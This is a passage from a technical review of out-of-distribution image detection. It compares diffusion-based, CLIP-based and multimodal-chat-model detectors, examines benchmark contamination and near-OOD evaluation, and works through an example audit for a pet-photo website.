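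Heng and colleagues' experiments also suggest this. Their models trained on ImageNet or on faces could turn pictures from quite different datasets into nearly pure noise, as they would with familiar images. DiffPath depends on this ability, but it is a weakness in a detector based on reconstruction error.

This leaves the question open for web-scale models. A direct test would compare the errors of an unmodified Stable Diffusion on ImageNet images and on images of other classes, matched for complexity and resolution. Reliable detection would require the errors of individual images in the two sets to overlap very little, not just a difference in average error.

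### The objection to using an image's probability

Even a perfect model of the known images may be a poor detector. Li and colleagues argue that a detector should ask whether an image is more likely to have come from another source. By Bayes' rule,

$$p(\text{OOD}\mid x)\propto\frac{p(x\mid\text{OOD})}{p(x)}$$

where *p*(*x*) is the probability of the image under the known data. A generative model of the known data estimates only the bottom of this fraction. An image can be improbable among pictures of pets and even more improbable elsewhere, such as a photograph of a dog in an unusual costume.

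Li and colleagues illustrate this with one-dimensional data. Known values follow a normal distribution with mean 0, outside values follow one with mean 2, and both have a standard deviation of 1. The best model of the known values is a normal distribution with mean 0. Used as a detector, it gives −2 and 2 the same score, although 2 is far more likely to be an outside value, and its AUROC is 85.5%. A model with its mean moved far below zero fits the known data very poorly, but it ranks lower values as more familiar, which is the best possible ranking here and gives an AUROC of 92.1%.

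Probability also depends on details that may be irrelevant to the task. Li and colleagues imagine known data with 1,000 breeds of dog and 10 breeds of cat. If cats and dogs are equally common, a typical dog breed is 100 times rarer than a typical cat breed. A model that learns these frequencies will rate dogs as far less familiar than cats, though the website accepts both. A better detector would model only the features that distinguish known images from others, but those features depend on which images the website is meant to reject.

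Their experiments show the same conflict. They fitted normal distributions to the ImageNet features of a standard classifier, and detection improved steadily as they deliberately made the fit worse. They also used the diffusion loss of the Diffusion Transformer as a score, with ImageNet as the known data. This score detected the plants in iNaturalist fairly well but failed completely on textures, the kind of image the model had reconstructed so accurately.

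#### How far the positive results answer it

The best reply is that a detector can use a diffusion model without using its estimate of *p*(*x*). DiffPath reduces each image to six numbers and models only those. Liu and colleagues use the diffusion model to alter the image, then compare the result with the original using a classifier's features. Both methods follow Li and colleagues' own advice to model a simpler description of the image, and both did well on some tests where likelihood fails. On CIFAR-10 against house numbers, likelihood had an AUROC of 9.1%, while DiffPath reached at least 85% whether its diffusion model was trained on ImageNet or on faces.

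Text prompts offer a more direct answer because they can supply the other source. Comparing the error under "dog" with the error under "wolf" or an empty prompt estimates the ratio of probabilities that the formula requires. Someone still has to choose the alternative prompts, and "wolf" will not help much with a screenshot of an unfamiliar app.

The reply works less well for new classes that look like the known ones. DiffPath's AUROC of 58% to 59% on CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100 suggests that its six numbers mainly describe a picture's style. Li and colleagues' argument explains why a better image model is not automatically a better detector, though it does not rule out every diffusion-based detector. So far, the strongest results come from methods that combine a diffusion model with something else, such as a classifier or images of the known classes.

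### Generating images to train a detector

Diffusion models can also generate unfamiliar images for training a detector before any uploads arrive. Ordinary photographs of other things could work too, but someone has to collect them and check that none shows a known class. The most useful training images resemble the known classes, because a detector can usually reject very different images without extra training.

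Dream-OOD, a method by Du, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Dream the Impossible*, creates such pictures by altering the vector that would normally stand for a class name in Stable Diffusion's prompt:

1. Train an image encoder so that pictures of each known class have vectors close to the vector of its name in Stable Diffusion's text encoder.
2. Find training pictures whose vectors lie at the edge of the known data, far from most of their neighbours.
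3. Add random noise to these vectors and keep the results that lie farthest from the known data.
4. Put each new vector into the prompt in place of the class name and generate a picture.

A classifier then trains on the known classes while a small extra network learns to separate real images from generated ones. With 100 ImageNet classes as the known classes, this method had an average FPR95 of 38.76%, compared with 48.68% for the energy score on an ordinary classifier. Accuracy on the known classes hardly changed, going from 87.64% to 87.54%.

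Training on unfamiliar images can make a classifier worse at recognizing known classes in new styles or conditions, which this accuracy figure does not measure. Li and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 classifier to be uncertain about a collection of real outside images. Detection of new classes mostly improved, but accuracy on known classes in new styles or conditions fell by more than 10%. Generated images close to the known classes could have the same effect, though Li and colleagues did not test them.

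OAL, which Gao and colleagues propose in the paper that describes DiffGuard, is meant to protect accuracy by also training the classifier to match an existing one. It uses Stable Diffusion's compressed representations without decoding them into pictures. On CIFAR-100 it raised accuracy slightly, from 76.22% to 76.89%, but its average AUROC of 83.36% was no better than the 83.67% of a simple nearest-neighbour score that needs no generated data.

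#### Steering the generator with a classifier

Small changes to a prompt vector can have unpredictable effects on the picture, so *GOOD* (Gao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) steers the generation itself. It starts from a prompt that names a known class and changes the picture at each denoising step to make it less familiar to an existing classifier. One version lowers the picture's energy score, defined earlier, and the other moves the picture's features away from those of real training images. Small changes leave the picture too similar to the known class and large ones make it too easy to reject, so *GOOD* mixes pictures made with changes of different sizes.

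On the same 100 ImageNet classes, GOOD reached an FPR95 of 17.68%, less than half of Dream-OOD's. Much of this improvement came from a new detection score. Training on the generated pictures lowered the original classifier's FPR95 by about 18 points, to 30.82% with the ordinary energy score, and switching to the new score lowered it by about another 13 points.

The new score is a weighted combination of energy and the distance to the nearest training images. The weights come from comparing the whole set of test images with a set of known ones, which is harder to do on a working website. A test collection may consist entirely of textures, but if only 1% of a website's uploads are unfamiliar, the uploads as a whole will look much like ordinary pet photos, and the weights will be different.

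#### Improving CLIP with generated images

*Synthesizing Near-Boundary OOD Samples for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) adapts this approach to CLIP and negative labels. Its method, SynOOD, first has a multimodal chat model list what surrounds the main object in an ImageNet photograph, which for a panda might be bamboo, leaves and a railing. Stable Diffusion then redraws the photograph with this list as its prompt, and a standard classifier's energy score guides three rounds of changes that replace the object with its surroundings. In one example, lipsticks become flowers in the same setting.

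CLIP assigns each generated picture its best-matching negative label. SynOOD then trains a small layer on top of the image encoder and adjusts the vectors of about half of the negative labels, so that the pictures match their labels more closely. It uses about 50,000 ImageNet photographs, each paired with a generated picture. The table shows FPR95 on the usual ImageNet test with CLIP-B.

| Collection | NegLabel | SynOOD |
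|---|---|---|
| iNaturalist | 1.91% | 1.57% |
| SUN | 20.53% | 20.46% |
| Places | 35.59% | 12.12% |
| Textures | 43.56% | 22.94% |
| Average | 25.40% | 14.27% |

Average AUROC rose from 94.21% to 97.01%. The guided changes mattered, because images generated from the negative labels alone lowered FPR95 only to 21.93%. But other methods had already achieved part of the improvement over NegLabel. CSP, which also builds on NegLabel, had an FPR95 of 17.51% in the same comparison.

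SynOOD's pictures are meant to help with images close to the known classes, but they improved detection of those images only slightly. FPR95 fell from 74.74% to 71.68% on a group of near-OOD collections and from 25.73% to 17.11% on far-OOD collections. This may be partly because SynOOD replaces an object with its surroundings, which teaches a detector to reject bamboo without a panda but not an animal that resembles a panda. On the pet website, the pictures would help more with detecting an empty sofa than a wolf.

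### Running cost

CLIP detectors are fast, and NegLabel takes about a millisecond per image. SynOOD takes less than two milliseconds because it needs the diffusion model only to prepare the training pictures. That preparation is slow, but the website has to do it only once for each list of classes.

Detectors that use a diffusion model on every upload need much more computing time. Heng and colleagues report that one step takes 0.25 seconds for a batch of 256 images of 32 × 32 pixels on one graphics card, or about a millisecond per image. DiffPath's ten steps therefore take about 10 milliseconds per image. At the same speed, the 350 runs of DDPM-OOD would take about a third of a second and the 10,000 runs of LMD about ten seconds. Larger images take longer, with DiffPath needing about 37 milliseconds at 64 × 64 pixels.

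Comparing prompts takes more computation as the list grows, because the network has to run again for each name. With 50 draws of noise per name, a two-class pet website would need 100 runs per upload, while ImageNet's 1,000 classes would need 50,000. With CLIP, a longer list only adds comparisons with stored vectors.

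## Checking whether a test result will hold in use

Many of the detectors described so far have an AUROC above 90% on the usual ImageNet test. They may not get similar results on the pet website, because its uploads will differ from the test images and some of the test images labeled OOD are not OOD.

### Near and far images

The usual ImageNet test is a poor measure of how well a method detects lookalikes, such as a wolf on a website for dogs. The OpenOOD benchmark reports results for near-OOD and far-OOD images separately. With ImageNet as the known data, the near group contains NINCO and SSB-hard, whose 1,000 classes were chosen by their distance from ImageNet's classes in the WordNet hierarchy. The far group contains iNaturalist, Textures and OpenImage-O, a varied collection of photographs. The table gives results published with ANTS, which has a chat model describe likely OOD images.

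| Method | AUROC, near | AUROC, far | FPR95, near | FPR95, far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCM | 60.11% | 84.77% | 79.02% | 68.54% |
| EOE | 66.94% | 89.14% | 82.93% | 46.73% |
| NegLabel | 76.92% | 93.30% | 68.18% | 27.34% |
| AdaNeg | 76.70% | 96.43% | 67.51% | 17.31% |
| ANTS | 82.15% | 96.50% | 60.98% | 15.38% |
| Four methods that need labelled images | 78.97% to 82.16% | 90.98% to 96.05% | not reported | not reported |

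Every method did much worse on near-OOD images. ANTS, the best CLIP method, still accepted about three in five of them, and its AUROC was no higher than that of the best method that used labelled images.

The usual test doesn't show this because it has no near-OOD group. Two of its four collections, iNaturalist and Textures, are in OpenOOD's far group, and the other two contain scenes. Progress on the usual test may therefore not carry over to near-OOD images. AdaNeg lowered FPR95 on the usual test from NegLabel's 25.40% to 18.92%, but the two methods are almost tied on near-OOD images.

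The figures for MCM in this table may be too pessimistic. In the usual test, the same researchers list an FPR95 for MCM of 32.20% on iNaturalist and 58.50% on Textures. Even if MCM had accepted every image in OpenImage-O, its average over the far group would be 63.57%, below the 68.54% in the table, so the two sets of results must come from different settings or different versions of the collections. Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein (2023), who introduced NINCO in *In or Out?*, measured an AUROC on it of 74.9% for MCM with CLIP-B and 81.1% with CLIP-L. They still concluded that zero-shot CLIP was not competitive with trained ImageNet classifiers on NINCO. Their best detector, a classifier pre-trained on a larger set of ImageNet classes and scored by Mahalanobis distance, reached 95.0%.

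The number of known classes also affects how well a method detects lookalikes. With ten ImageNet classes as known and twenty similar ones as OOD, MCM has an AUROC of 98.71%, far above its near-OOD results when all 1,000 classes are known.

#### Results for each kind of image

A detector can also miss almost all images of some kinds even when its average result is much better. Bitterwolf and colleagues' best detector accepted 27.5% of images on average over NINCO's 64 classes, but it accepted 98% of the Galápagos fur seals, which classifiers often confuse with sea lions, and 84% of the doughnuts, which they often confuse with bagels. They therefore recommend publishing the result for every OOD class. Someone running a website that mostly receives pictures of one unfamiliar animal needs the figure for that animal.

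They also tested detectors on 17 sets of simple artificial images, such as plain black or white pictures, and suggest counting a set as failed if the detector accepts more than 10% of its images. Some detectors that did well on photographs failed badly on these sets. With one pre-trained classifier, Mahalanobis distance accepted every black, white and grey image. Zero-shot CLIP did well. Such images are worth including in a test because a blocked lens or a failed upload can produce them, and they take only minutes to make.

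### Known objects in the OOD images

Researchers usually build a test by taking a collection of images and leaving out the categories that overlap with the known classes. Bitterwolf and colleagues checked how well this works by inspecting 400 random images from each of several collections. They ignored unclear cases and counted the images that contained an object from one of ImageNet's 1,000 classes.

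| Collection | Where it appears | Images with a known object |
|---|---|---|
| Places | usual ImageNet test | 59.5% |
| Textures | usual test and OpenOOD's far group | 25.6% |
| iNaturalist | usual test and OpenOOD's far group | 2.5% |
| OpenImage-O | OpenOOD's far group | 4.9% |
| SSB-hard | OpenOOD's near group | 41.6% |

Some categories overlap by definition. The scenes from Places include hayfields, for example, and "hay" is an ImageNet class. In other cases the known object happens to be in the picture, such as an aeroplane in a photograph of the sky.

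These images penalise detectors that recognise the known object. In one example, a strong classifier detected a pole beside an empty desert road and confidently labelled the image "pole", which is an ImageNet class. The test counted this as an error. A weaker classifier missed the pole, had low confidence and got credit for rejecting the image.

Cleaning the test sets can therefore change the gap between methods as well as their scores. When Bitterwolf and colleagues removed images containing known objects from their Places sample, one classifier's FPR95 fell by 19.6 percentage points with MSP and by 26.3 with Mahalanobis distance.

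Because so many Places pictures contain a known object, very low error rates on Places also look suspicious. Suppose a detector accepts 95% of the pictures with a known object, as it does for ImageNet photographs, and rejects all the others. Its FPR95 on Places would be 0.595 × 95%, or about 57%. NegLabel's was 35.59% and SynOOD's was 12.12%. If the estimate of 59.5% is right, SynOOD must have rejected at least about four in five of the pictures that contain a known object. Some users may want these rejections, since a parked car in the background doesn't make a street scene a picture of a car. But a lower FPR95 on Places can then come partly from a detector being less sensitive to known objects.

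#### Two cleaned collections

NINCO ("No ImageNet Class Objects") contains 5,879 images. Bitterwolf and colleagues checked dictionary definitions and biological classifications before choosing each class, then inspected every image themselves. They removed doubtful images and any in which an object from an ImageNet class was even partly visible. ANTS still had an FPR95 of 59.23% on NINCO, close to its 62.73% on SSB-hard, so mislabelled images do not explain its weak near-OOD results.

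In *ImageNet-OOD*, Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky (2023) also wanted OOD images that differ from ImageNet's in what they show but not in how they look. They took their images from ImageNet-21K, the larger collection that ImageNet's 1,000 classes come from. They removed those classes and any broader or narrower versions of them, such as "frozen dessert", which is broader than the ImageNet class "ice cream". They then spent 20 hours choosing classes by hand and six hours reviewing the images. The resulting dataset has 31,807 images in 637 classes.

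Scores newer than MSP lost most of their advantage over it on ImageNet-OOD. Yang and colleagues tested eight of them on 13 networks trained on ImageNet. The best one on OpenImage-O beat MSP by 5.5 points of AUROC there but trailed it by 0.3 points on ImageNet-OOD, where none of the eight beat MSP by as much as one point. The newer scores had apparently benefited from differences in how the images looked. Some scores flagged blurry photographs as unfamiliar even on networks with random weights, which had not learned any classes.

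These results come from ordinary classifiers, so they don't show that CLIP's progress since MCM would disappear too. Yang and colleagues left all living things out of ImageNet-OOD because WordNet classifies them inconsistently, so it can't be used to test whether a detector would catch a wolf. The review took one person less than a second per image, and some known objects may remain. NINCO covers many animals and was checked more carefully, but it has far fewer classes. Both are still in use, for instance in *Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025), and it makes sense to test on both.

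### Overlap with the training data

CLIP may score higher on a test than it would in use if its training data included the test images or very similar ones. Radford and colleagues looked for copies of images from 35 test datasets in CLIP's training data. They used an automatic duplicate detector and checked its matches by eye to set a cutoff for each dataset. The median overlap was 2.2% and the average was 3.2%. Nine datasets had no detected overlap. Leaving out the matched images rarely changed CLIP's accuracy by more than 0.1 percentage points. The largest change was 0.6 points, on a bird dataset with an overlap of 12.1%.

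This is reassuring about copied images, but Radford and colleagues could not tell how many copies the detector missed among 400 million training images. The matched images may also be easier or harder than the rest. In one video dataset, many of the matches were black frames, which made accuracy on the matched images appear 20% lower. The check also measured how well CLIP classifies images, not how well it detects unfamiliar ones.

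More importantly, it looked for copies of particular images, not for familiar categories. A photograph of a wolf taken yesterday has no copy in the training data, but CLIP has probably learned from many other pictures of wolves. In their survey of CLIP-based detectors, Li and colleagues argue that such familiarity can inflate results, especially for methods that add text about outside classes. These methods may recognise the OOD images from training instead of inferring that they are unfamiliar. The survey recommends testing on specialised images, such as tissue slides and satellite pictures.

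One reply is that, under the definition Miyai and colleagues use, whether an image counts as unfamiliar depends only on the user's list of names. It is therefore legitimate for a model to reject a wolf by using what it knows about how wolves look. A test on common animals and household objects is fair for the pet website, because most uploads will also show common things.

The reply does not help a user whose images are rare on the web. Radford and colleagues found almost no images resembling MNIST's handwritten digits in CLIP's training data, and CLIP classified only 88% of the digits correctly, fewer than a simple linear model trained on the raw pixels. Islam and colleagues' medical tests are closer to what the survey recommends. MCM failed on their tissue images, perhaps partly because the task had only one known class. The satellite experiments described earlier did not test CLIP as a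 detector.

Two experiments with trained classifiers give mixed evidence on how much it helps detection to have the unfamiliar classes in the pre-training data. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li and colleagues compared 54 models and found that AUROC on ImageNet-OOD jumped for the best models pre-trained on ImageNet-21K, which contains the OOD classes, although their accuracy on the known classes was about the same as that of comparable models. Bitterwolf and colleagues compared NINCO classes that are in ImageNet-21K with those that are not, and saw no substantial difference in how much pre-training helped. This second comparison is more direct, because a more varied training set could improve detection even for classes it doesn't contain. But the comparison covers only 64 classes, so it could easily miss a moderate effect.

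### Uncertainty about the label

Many scores, including MSP, treat uncertainty about the label as a sign that an image is unfamiliar. In the same paper, Li and colleagues argue that this confuses which known class fits an image best with whether any of them fits. For example, a classifier trained on cats and dogs may give the two labels similar probabilities for a photograph of a cat and a dog together, although both animals belong to known classes. For a photograph of a wolf, it may give "dog" a high probability, although neither label is right.

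They tested the first kind of error with ImageNet photographs that human annotators had given several correct labels. The models were four trained ImageNet classifiers and DINOv2, a large model that learned from images without labels. Uncertainty was much higher on these photographs than on other known images, and the scores separated these photographs from ImageNet-OOD with an AUROC of only about 60%. Yang and colleagues measured about 80% for MSP with ordinary ImageNet photographs as the known data, though they used different networks.

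Li and colleagues illustrated the opposite error with the "striped" pictures in Textures, which the scores could not distinguish from known images. Bitterwolf and colleagues note that many of those pictures show zebras, a known class, which weakens the example. A smaller experiment without this problem used a network that had learned only to tell cars from trucks. It labelled many dogs as trucks, with about the same confidence as for real trucks.

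Measuring distances between image features does not always help. Li and colleagues trained another network on aeroplanes, cats and trucks and tested it on dogs. Training had not required the network to distinguish cats from dogs, so its features for the two overlapped almost completely, and Mahalanobis distance detected the dogs with an AUROC of only 53.7%.

#### Larger models

Larger models learn more varied features, so Li and colleagues tested whether scale solves the problem. For each of twelve models, they trained a linear classifier to distinguish ImageNet images from ImageNet-OOD images using the model's features. A real detector could not be trained this way, since it has no examples of the OOD images. The classifier's AUROC estimates how much information the features contain about the difference between the two sets.

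Even with the largest DINOv2 model, this AUROC was more than five points below 100%. Li and colleagues call the shortfall irreducible, but a more flexible classifier might find differences that a linear one misses. It matters more in practice that the best real detector did worse than the linear classifier on every model, because the features contained useful information that the detectors did not isolate.

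In a related test on four smaller models, keeping only the most useful directions in the features raised the AUROC of Mahalanobis distance by over ten points on average. Finding those directions required the OOD images, and directions chosen for one OOD collection could make detection worse on another. Which features to keep therefore depends on what the detector is supposed to reject, and that is hard to know in advance.

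#### How far this applies to CLIP

The argument about missing features is weaker for CLIP. Training only on cats, aeroplanes and trucks doesn't require a network to learn what distinguishes a dog, but CLIP learned from captions that name dogs, wolves and many other things. Its features probably contain much of the information needed to tell these things apart.

The argument about uncertainty still applies to scores that use only the known names. If the list contains only "cat" and "dog", MCM cannot compare "dog" with "wolf", even if CLIP can distinguish the two. With a long list, MCM at temperature 1 avoids part of the problem with multiple labels, as in the husky example. But with only two names, a photograph that matches both equally well gets the lowest possible score.

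Negative labels come closer to the right test because they compare the known names with other explanations of the image. An experiment by Li and colleagues with an extra "other" class suggests that this approach is limited when it lacks alternatives close to the known classes. They trained a network to recognise keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of "other". It recognised bottles and cans as "other" but did poorly on hamsters and mice, which are closer to the known classes. A dictionary offers thousands of alternatives instead of two, but NegLabel leaves out many of the words closest to the known names, which may explain its weak near-OOD results.

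Uncertainty about the label can still be useful for catching wrong labels of any kind. Yang and colleagues found that the highest logit was 0.7 points better than MSP at separating ImageNet from ImageNet-OOD. The gain came from giving higher scores to ImageNet photographs that the classifier had mislabelled, not from giving lower scores to OOD images. When they counted mislabelled photographs as images to reject, MSP scored 86.9% and the highest logit 84.1%. A website that wants to avoid showing wrong labels should therefore prefer MSP here, despite its slightly lower score in the standard test.

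### An example audit

Suppose a supplier offers the pet website a detector with an advertised FPR95 of 15%. The figure is an average over the usual four collections, with ImageNet's 1,000 classes as the known ones. The detector compares each upload with "cat", "dog" and 500 negative labels, and its score is the higher of the softmax shares for "cat" and "dog".

The website sets a threshold that accepts 950 of 1,000 photographs from its own users. It then collects 200 pictures of furniture, gardens and other scenes, and 200 of wolves, foxes and rabbits. Staff find that 24 of the animal pictures also show a cat or a dog. The detector had accepted 18 of those 24.

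| Test images | Number | Accepted | Share accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Furniture, gardens and other scenes | 200 | 6 | 3% |
| Other animals, as collected | 200 | 90 | 45% |
| Other animals, after removing cats and dogs | 176 | 72 | 41% |

The last figure is based on 176 pictures, so it is uncertain by about seven percentage points either way. If 60 of the next 100 unfamiliar uploads show other animals and 40 show scenes, the detector will accept about 26 of them, compared with the 15 expected from the advertised rate.

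The animal pictures came from the web, so CLIP may have trained on some of them. The website's staff repeat the test with 100 new photographs they took themselves, and the detector accepts 43. This is close to the earlier 41%, so any overlap with CLIP's training images does not seem to have inflated the first result.

Finally, staff look at the 50 user photographs that the detector rejected. Thirty of them show a cat and a dog together, although only 60 of the 1,000 photographs do. The detector rejected half of the photographs with both animals and only about 2% of the others, because the two names split the softmax total. The website can fix this by adding the two shares, as NegLabel does. It then has to set a new threshold and test the wolves, foxes and rabbits again.

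## Applying the same tests to multimodal chat models

A multimodal chat model takes a picture and written instructions and answers in words. The pet website could send each upload to one and ask whether it shows a cat, a dog or neither. The prompt then lists the known classes, and the model processes all the names together. The model can also answer "none of these", which CLIP can do only with extra labels or a threshold.

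The score changes more, because CLIP computes a similarity for every name, while a chat model normally returns only text. The website therefore has to request a number, and the model might reply "dog, 90". The model produces the 90 by choosing likely text, as it does the rest of its answer, so the number may not reflect how well the picture fits the name. The model also computes a probability for each piece of text it writes. This answer probability is closer to CLIP's softmax value, but not every company gives users access to it.

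### A test with 200 class names

Kim, Lee and Hwang (2024), in *Reflexive Guidance*, built a detector from written confidence alone. They gave each model 200 ImageNet class names and one further option, "none of these classes". Without that option, the models often answered an unfamiliar picture with a name that was not on the list. The full prompt has four parts:

1. The task is to assign the picture to one of the 201 options.
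2. The model should choose "none of these classes" if it cannot classify the picture, if it is unsure, or if it would need another name.
3. The model should give every option a confidence from 0 to 100, with the highest going to its prediction. The numbers need not add up to 100.
4. Two sample answers show the format, one for a known class and one for a rejection. With a single sample, the models tended to copy it whatever the picture showed.

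The second part treats uncertainty about the label as a reason to reject the image. A model that cannot distinguish a husky from a malamute would therefore be following its instructions by rejecting a photograph of a dog.

To get a detection score, Kim and colleagues apply a softmax to all 201 numbers and keep the highest value among the known classes. If *c*ₖ is the written confidence for known class *k* and *c*₀ is the one for "none of these classes",

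$$S(x)=\max_{k\ge 1}\frac{\exp(c_k)}{\exp(c_0)+\sum_{j=1}^{K}\exp(c_j)}$$

Given a photograph of a centipede, GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, output scores of 40 for "centipede", 45 for "snail" and 80 for "none of these classes", with the explanation that the animal looked like a millipede. This rejection was wrong because "centipede" was on the list.

The main test used 23,031 images, of which 2,200 showed known classes. The rest were OOD images from the near and far groups of OpenOOD. More than half of these came from SSB-hard, so the averages over all OOD images mostly reflect performance on lookalikes. The comparison model is OpenCLIP, an open version of CLIP.

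| Model | Accuracy | AUROC, NINCO (near) | AUROC, SSB-hard (near) | AUROC, iNaturalist (far) | AUROC, all OOD | FPR95, all OOD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCLIP | 87.41% | 85.31% | 78.36% | 92.49% | 83.54% | 61.42% |
| GPT-4o | 89.78% | 92.08% | 81.41% | 97.58% | 88.50% | 23.50% |
| Gemini Pro 1.5 | 88.84% | 89.03% | 77.40% | 97.73% | 85.74% | 32.97% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 86.06% | 72.18% | 58.09% | 94.93% | 73.69% | 49.01% |
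| GLM-4v | 69.41% | 79.23% | 74.35% | 83.01% | 77.86% | 100% |
| InternVL2-76B | 88.30% | 72.27% | 62.39% | 95.57% | 74.14% | 100% |
| InternVL2-26B | 90.22% | 58.32% | 52.51% | 81.26% | 61.63% | 75.95% |

GPT-4o did better than OpenCLIP on every measure, without any training for the task. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did better than OpenCLIP on plants but much worse on lookalikes. The open models at the bottom of the table all had a lower overall AUROC than OpenCLIP.

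The comparison does not show that a chat model beats the best CLIP detectors, because it used a base-sized OpenCLIP model and did not include NegLabel or other methods that add negative labels. GPT-4o had a small lead over SCALE, a strong detector built on a trained ImageNet classifier. Its average AUROC was about 86.7% on the near collections and 96.9% on the far ones, compared with 84.84% and 93.98% for SCALE.

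#### Answers that give no score

CLIP returns a score for every image, but the chat models sometimes gave answers that Kim and colleagues could not use. GPT-4o gave a valid answer for 85.49% of the images, Claude 3.5 Sonnet for 80.39%, Gemini Pro 1.5 for 91.92% and Qwen-VL-Chat for less than 1%. Nearly all of GPT-4o's invalid answers were statements that it could not identify the image. Claude often gave a class name that was not on the list, and Gemini often predicted a class other than the one it had given the highest confidence.

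All the figures in the table exclude invalid answers, which could inflate the score of a model that declines hard images. The effect seems small for GPT-4o, since OpenCLIP's AUROC on the images GPT-4o answered was 84.32%, only slightly above its 83.54% on the whole set. On the 5,707 images that seven chat models all answered validly, GPT-4o reached 86.44% and OpenCLIP 81.69%.

The pet website would still have to decide whether to flag or accept these uploads. If the model failed to answer for 6% of pet photographs and the website flagged them all, it would exceed a 5% limit on wrongly flagged pets before applying any threshold. Accepting them all would let some unfamiliar images through. But some refusals are useful. All three companies' models declined to classify certain pictures of weapons and underwear in SSB-hard, which a pet website would want to flag anyway.

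A detailed prompt prevents many failures. InternVL2-76B made 1,280 format or content errors on 4,170 images when the prompt contained only the task and the description of the rejection option. Adding the rules and the two sample answers reduced the errors to 147.

#### Scores of 0 and 100

InternVL2-76B had an AUROC of 95.57% on plants, so it wasn't useless as a detector, even though its FPR95 was 100%. The FPR95 was that high because the model's scores were nearly all 0 or 100.

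Suppose a chat model gives a score of 100 to 90 of 100 pets and 20 of 100 wolves, and a score of 0 to the rest. A threshold between 0 and 100 accepts 90% of the pets and 20% of the wolves, which could be useful. But to accept at least 95% of the pets, the website has to lower the threshold to 0, which also accepts every wolf. FPR95 is then 100%, while AUROC, with ties counted as half, is 85%.

FPR95 can therefore jump when a few known images change. Kim and colleagues also ran the same prompt on a smaller sample of 4,170 images, and InternVL2-76B's FPR95 over all OOD images was 44.46% instead of 100%. Its AUROC hardly changed, at 75.30% instead of 74.14%. FPR95 probably differed because slightly more than 5% of known images scored 0 in the larger sample and slightly less than 5% did in the smaller one. For a detector like this, the shares of known and unknown images accepted at each usable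 threshold are more informative than FPR95.

The softmax probably makes the bunching worse. Applied directly to numbers from 0 to 100, it turns a five-point lead into a share of 99.3%, so scores of 60 for "dog" and 55 for "none" give almost the same result as scores of 100 and 0. But the written numbers are also extreme, with models often giving 100 to one option and 0 to all the others. InternVL2-76B did this more than GPT-4o.

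Bunched scores can still have a low expected calibration error (ECE). GPT-4o's ECE on known classes was 2.42%, about the same as OpenCLIP's 2.39%. LLaVA-v1.6, a small chat model, had an ECE of 4.40% although it labelled only 2.45% of the known images correctly. It rejected almost every image, so both its confidence in the known classes and its accuracy on them were low. ECE is never smaller than the gap between average confidence and accuracy, so LLaVA's average confidence must have been below 7%. Its AUROC on OOD images was 50.11%, about the same as guessing.

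#### The order of the names

CLIP encodes each class name separately, so the order of the list doesn't affect it, but a chat model reads the names in sequence. Kim and colleagues sorted the 200 classes into groups such as birds and vehicles, then moved the group containing the correct name to the start or end of the list. InternVL2-26B became more accurate and better at detection when that group came first. Both measures fell when it came last or when the order was random. One possible cause is that captions in the model's training data tend to mention the main object early.

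A website cannot use this to improve its detector, because it would have to know the right answer before writing the list. It can run each upload several times with the list in different orders and compare the answers, which takes more compute but shows which labels depend on the order. It should also use the same order when setting a threshold and when applying it.

### Letting the model suggest other labels

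InternVL2-26B had the highest accuracy in the table and the lowest AUROC. One of its errors suggests why. Shown a spider on a plant, it described the spider and its web correctly. The list of names included "spider web" but not "spider", so the model chose "spider web" with a confidence of 99.99 instead of using the rejection option. Kim and colleagues suggest that training on matched image-text pairs, or later training on human preferences, may make models less likely to go beyond the options in a prompt.

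Their remedy, ReGuide, gives the model more options to choose from:

1. The model looks at the picture and suggests 20 class names that resemble it and 20 that do not. A program removes duplicates and any name that is already on the known list.
2. A second prompt shows the picture again with the known classes, the suggested names and "none of these classes". The model writes a confidence for each, and the score is again the highest softmax value among the known classes.

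The suggestions act like the negative labels used with CLIP, except that they come from the image being tested. If the pet website received a photo of a wolf, the first step would probably suggest "wolf", and the second would let the model choose it over "dog". In one test, the suggestions changed a doughnut's label from "bagel" to "chocolate dipped donut".

The table shows results on the sample of 4,170 images. The last two columns give the share of OOD images accepted when the threshold accepts 95% or 90% of known images.

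| Model and source of added labels | AUROC | OOD accepted, at 95% | OOD accepted, at 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL2-26B, none | 63.11% | 73.12% | 73.12% |
| InternVL2-26B, known names | 65.88% | 62.64% | 62.41% |
| InternVL2-26B, image (ReGuide) | 93.19% | 10.27% | 10.24% |
| InternVL2-76B, none | 75.30% | 44.46% | 44.46% |
| InternVL2-76B, image (ReGuide) | 90.60% | 64.36% | 8.92% |
| GPT-4o, none | 89.85% | 19.34% | 15.62% |
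| GPT-4o, image (ReGuide) | 94.61% | 25.66% | 4.02% |

InternVL2-26B improved the most with ReGuide. It originally chose "none of these classes" for only 26.88% of the OOD images, but with ReGuide it chose either a suggested class name or "none of these classes" for 89.13%. For GPT-4o, the share rose from 83.92% to 95.97%. These figures do not depend on a threshold, so the bunching of scores does not distort them.

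Labels that GPT-4o suggested from the known names alone helped much less, partly because the comparison used the same 40 names for every image. NegLabel uses 10,000, and 40 can hardly cover everything that might appear. The result shows that a few names chosen for the image work better than a few chosen without seeing it, but a long fixed list might also work well.

#### Why FPR95 became worse

ReGuide raised GPT-4o's AUROC but also raised its FPR95, from 19.34% to 25.66%. Kim and colleagues trace this to a small group of known images whose ImageNet label fits poorly or names only one of several objects in the picture. For these images, a strong model can suggest a better name than the official label, then give that name high confidence and the known classes a very low score. Accepting 95% of known images requires a threshold low enough to include some of this group, which also lets in many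 OOD images. A threshold that accepts only 90% of known images can leave the group out, and at that threshold GPT-4o's error rate fell from 15.62% to 4.02%.

The figures at 90% confirm that a small group of images causes the problem. The sample contained only 400 known images, so FPR95 depended on at most the 20 lowest-scoring ones. The labels may not always be at fault, because a suggested name could also compete with a good label. For a toy poodle, the suggestions included "cockapoo" and "cavapoo", both poodle crosses.

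Kim and colleagues do not regard this as a fault of ReGuide, but it might be a problem for the pet website. If a visitor uploads a picture of a dog on a sofa and the model chooses "sofa", the website wrongly flags a dog, even if "sofa" fits the picture well. ZOC's generated words caused the same problem. Asking whether a cat or dog appears anywhere in the picture might avoid this.

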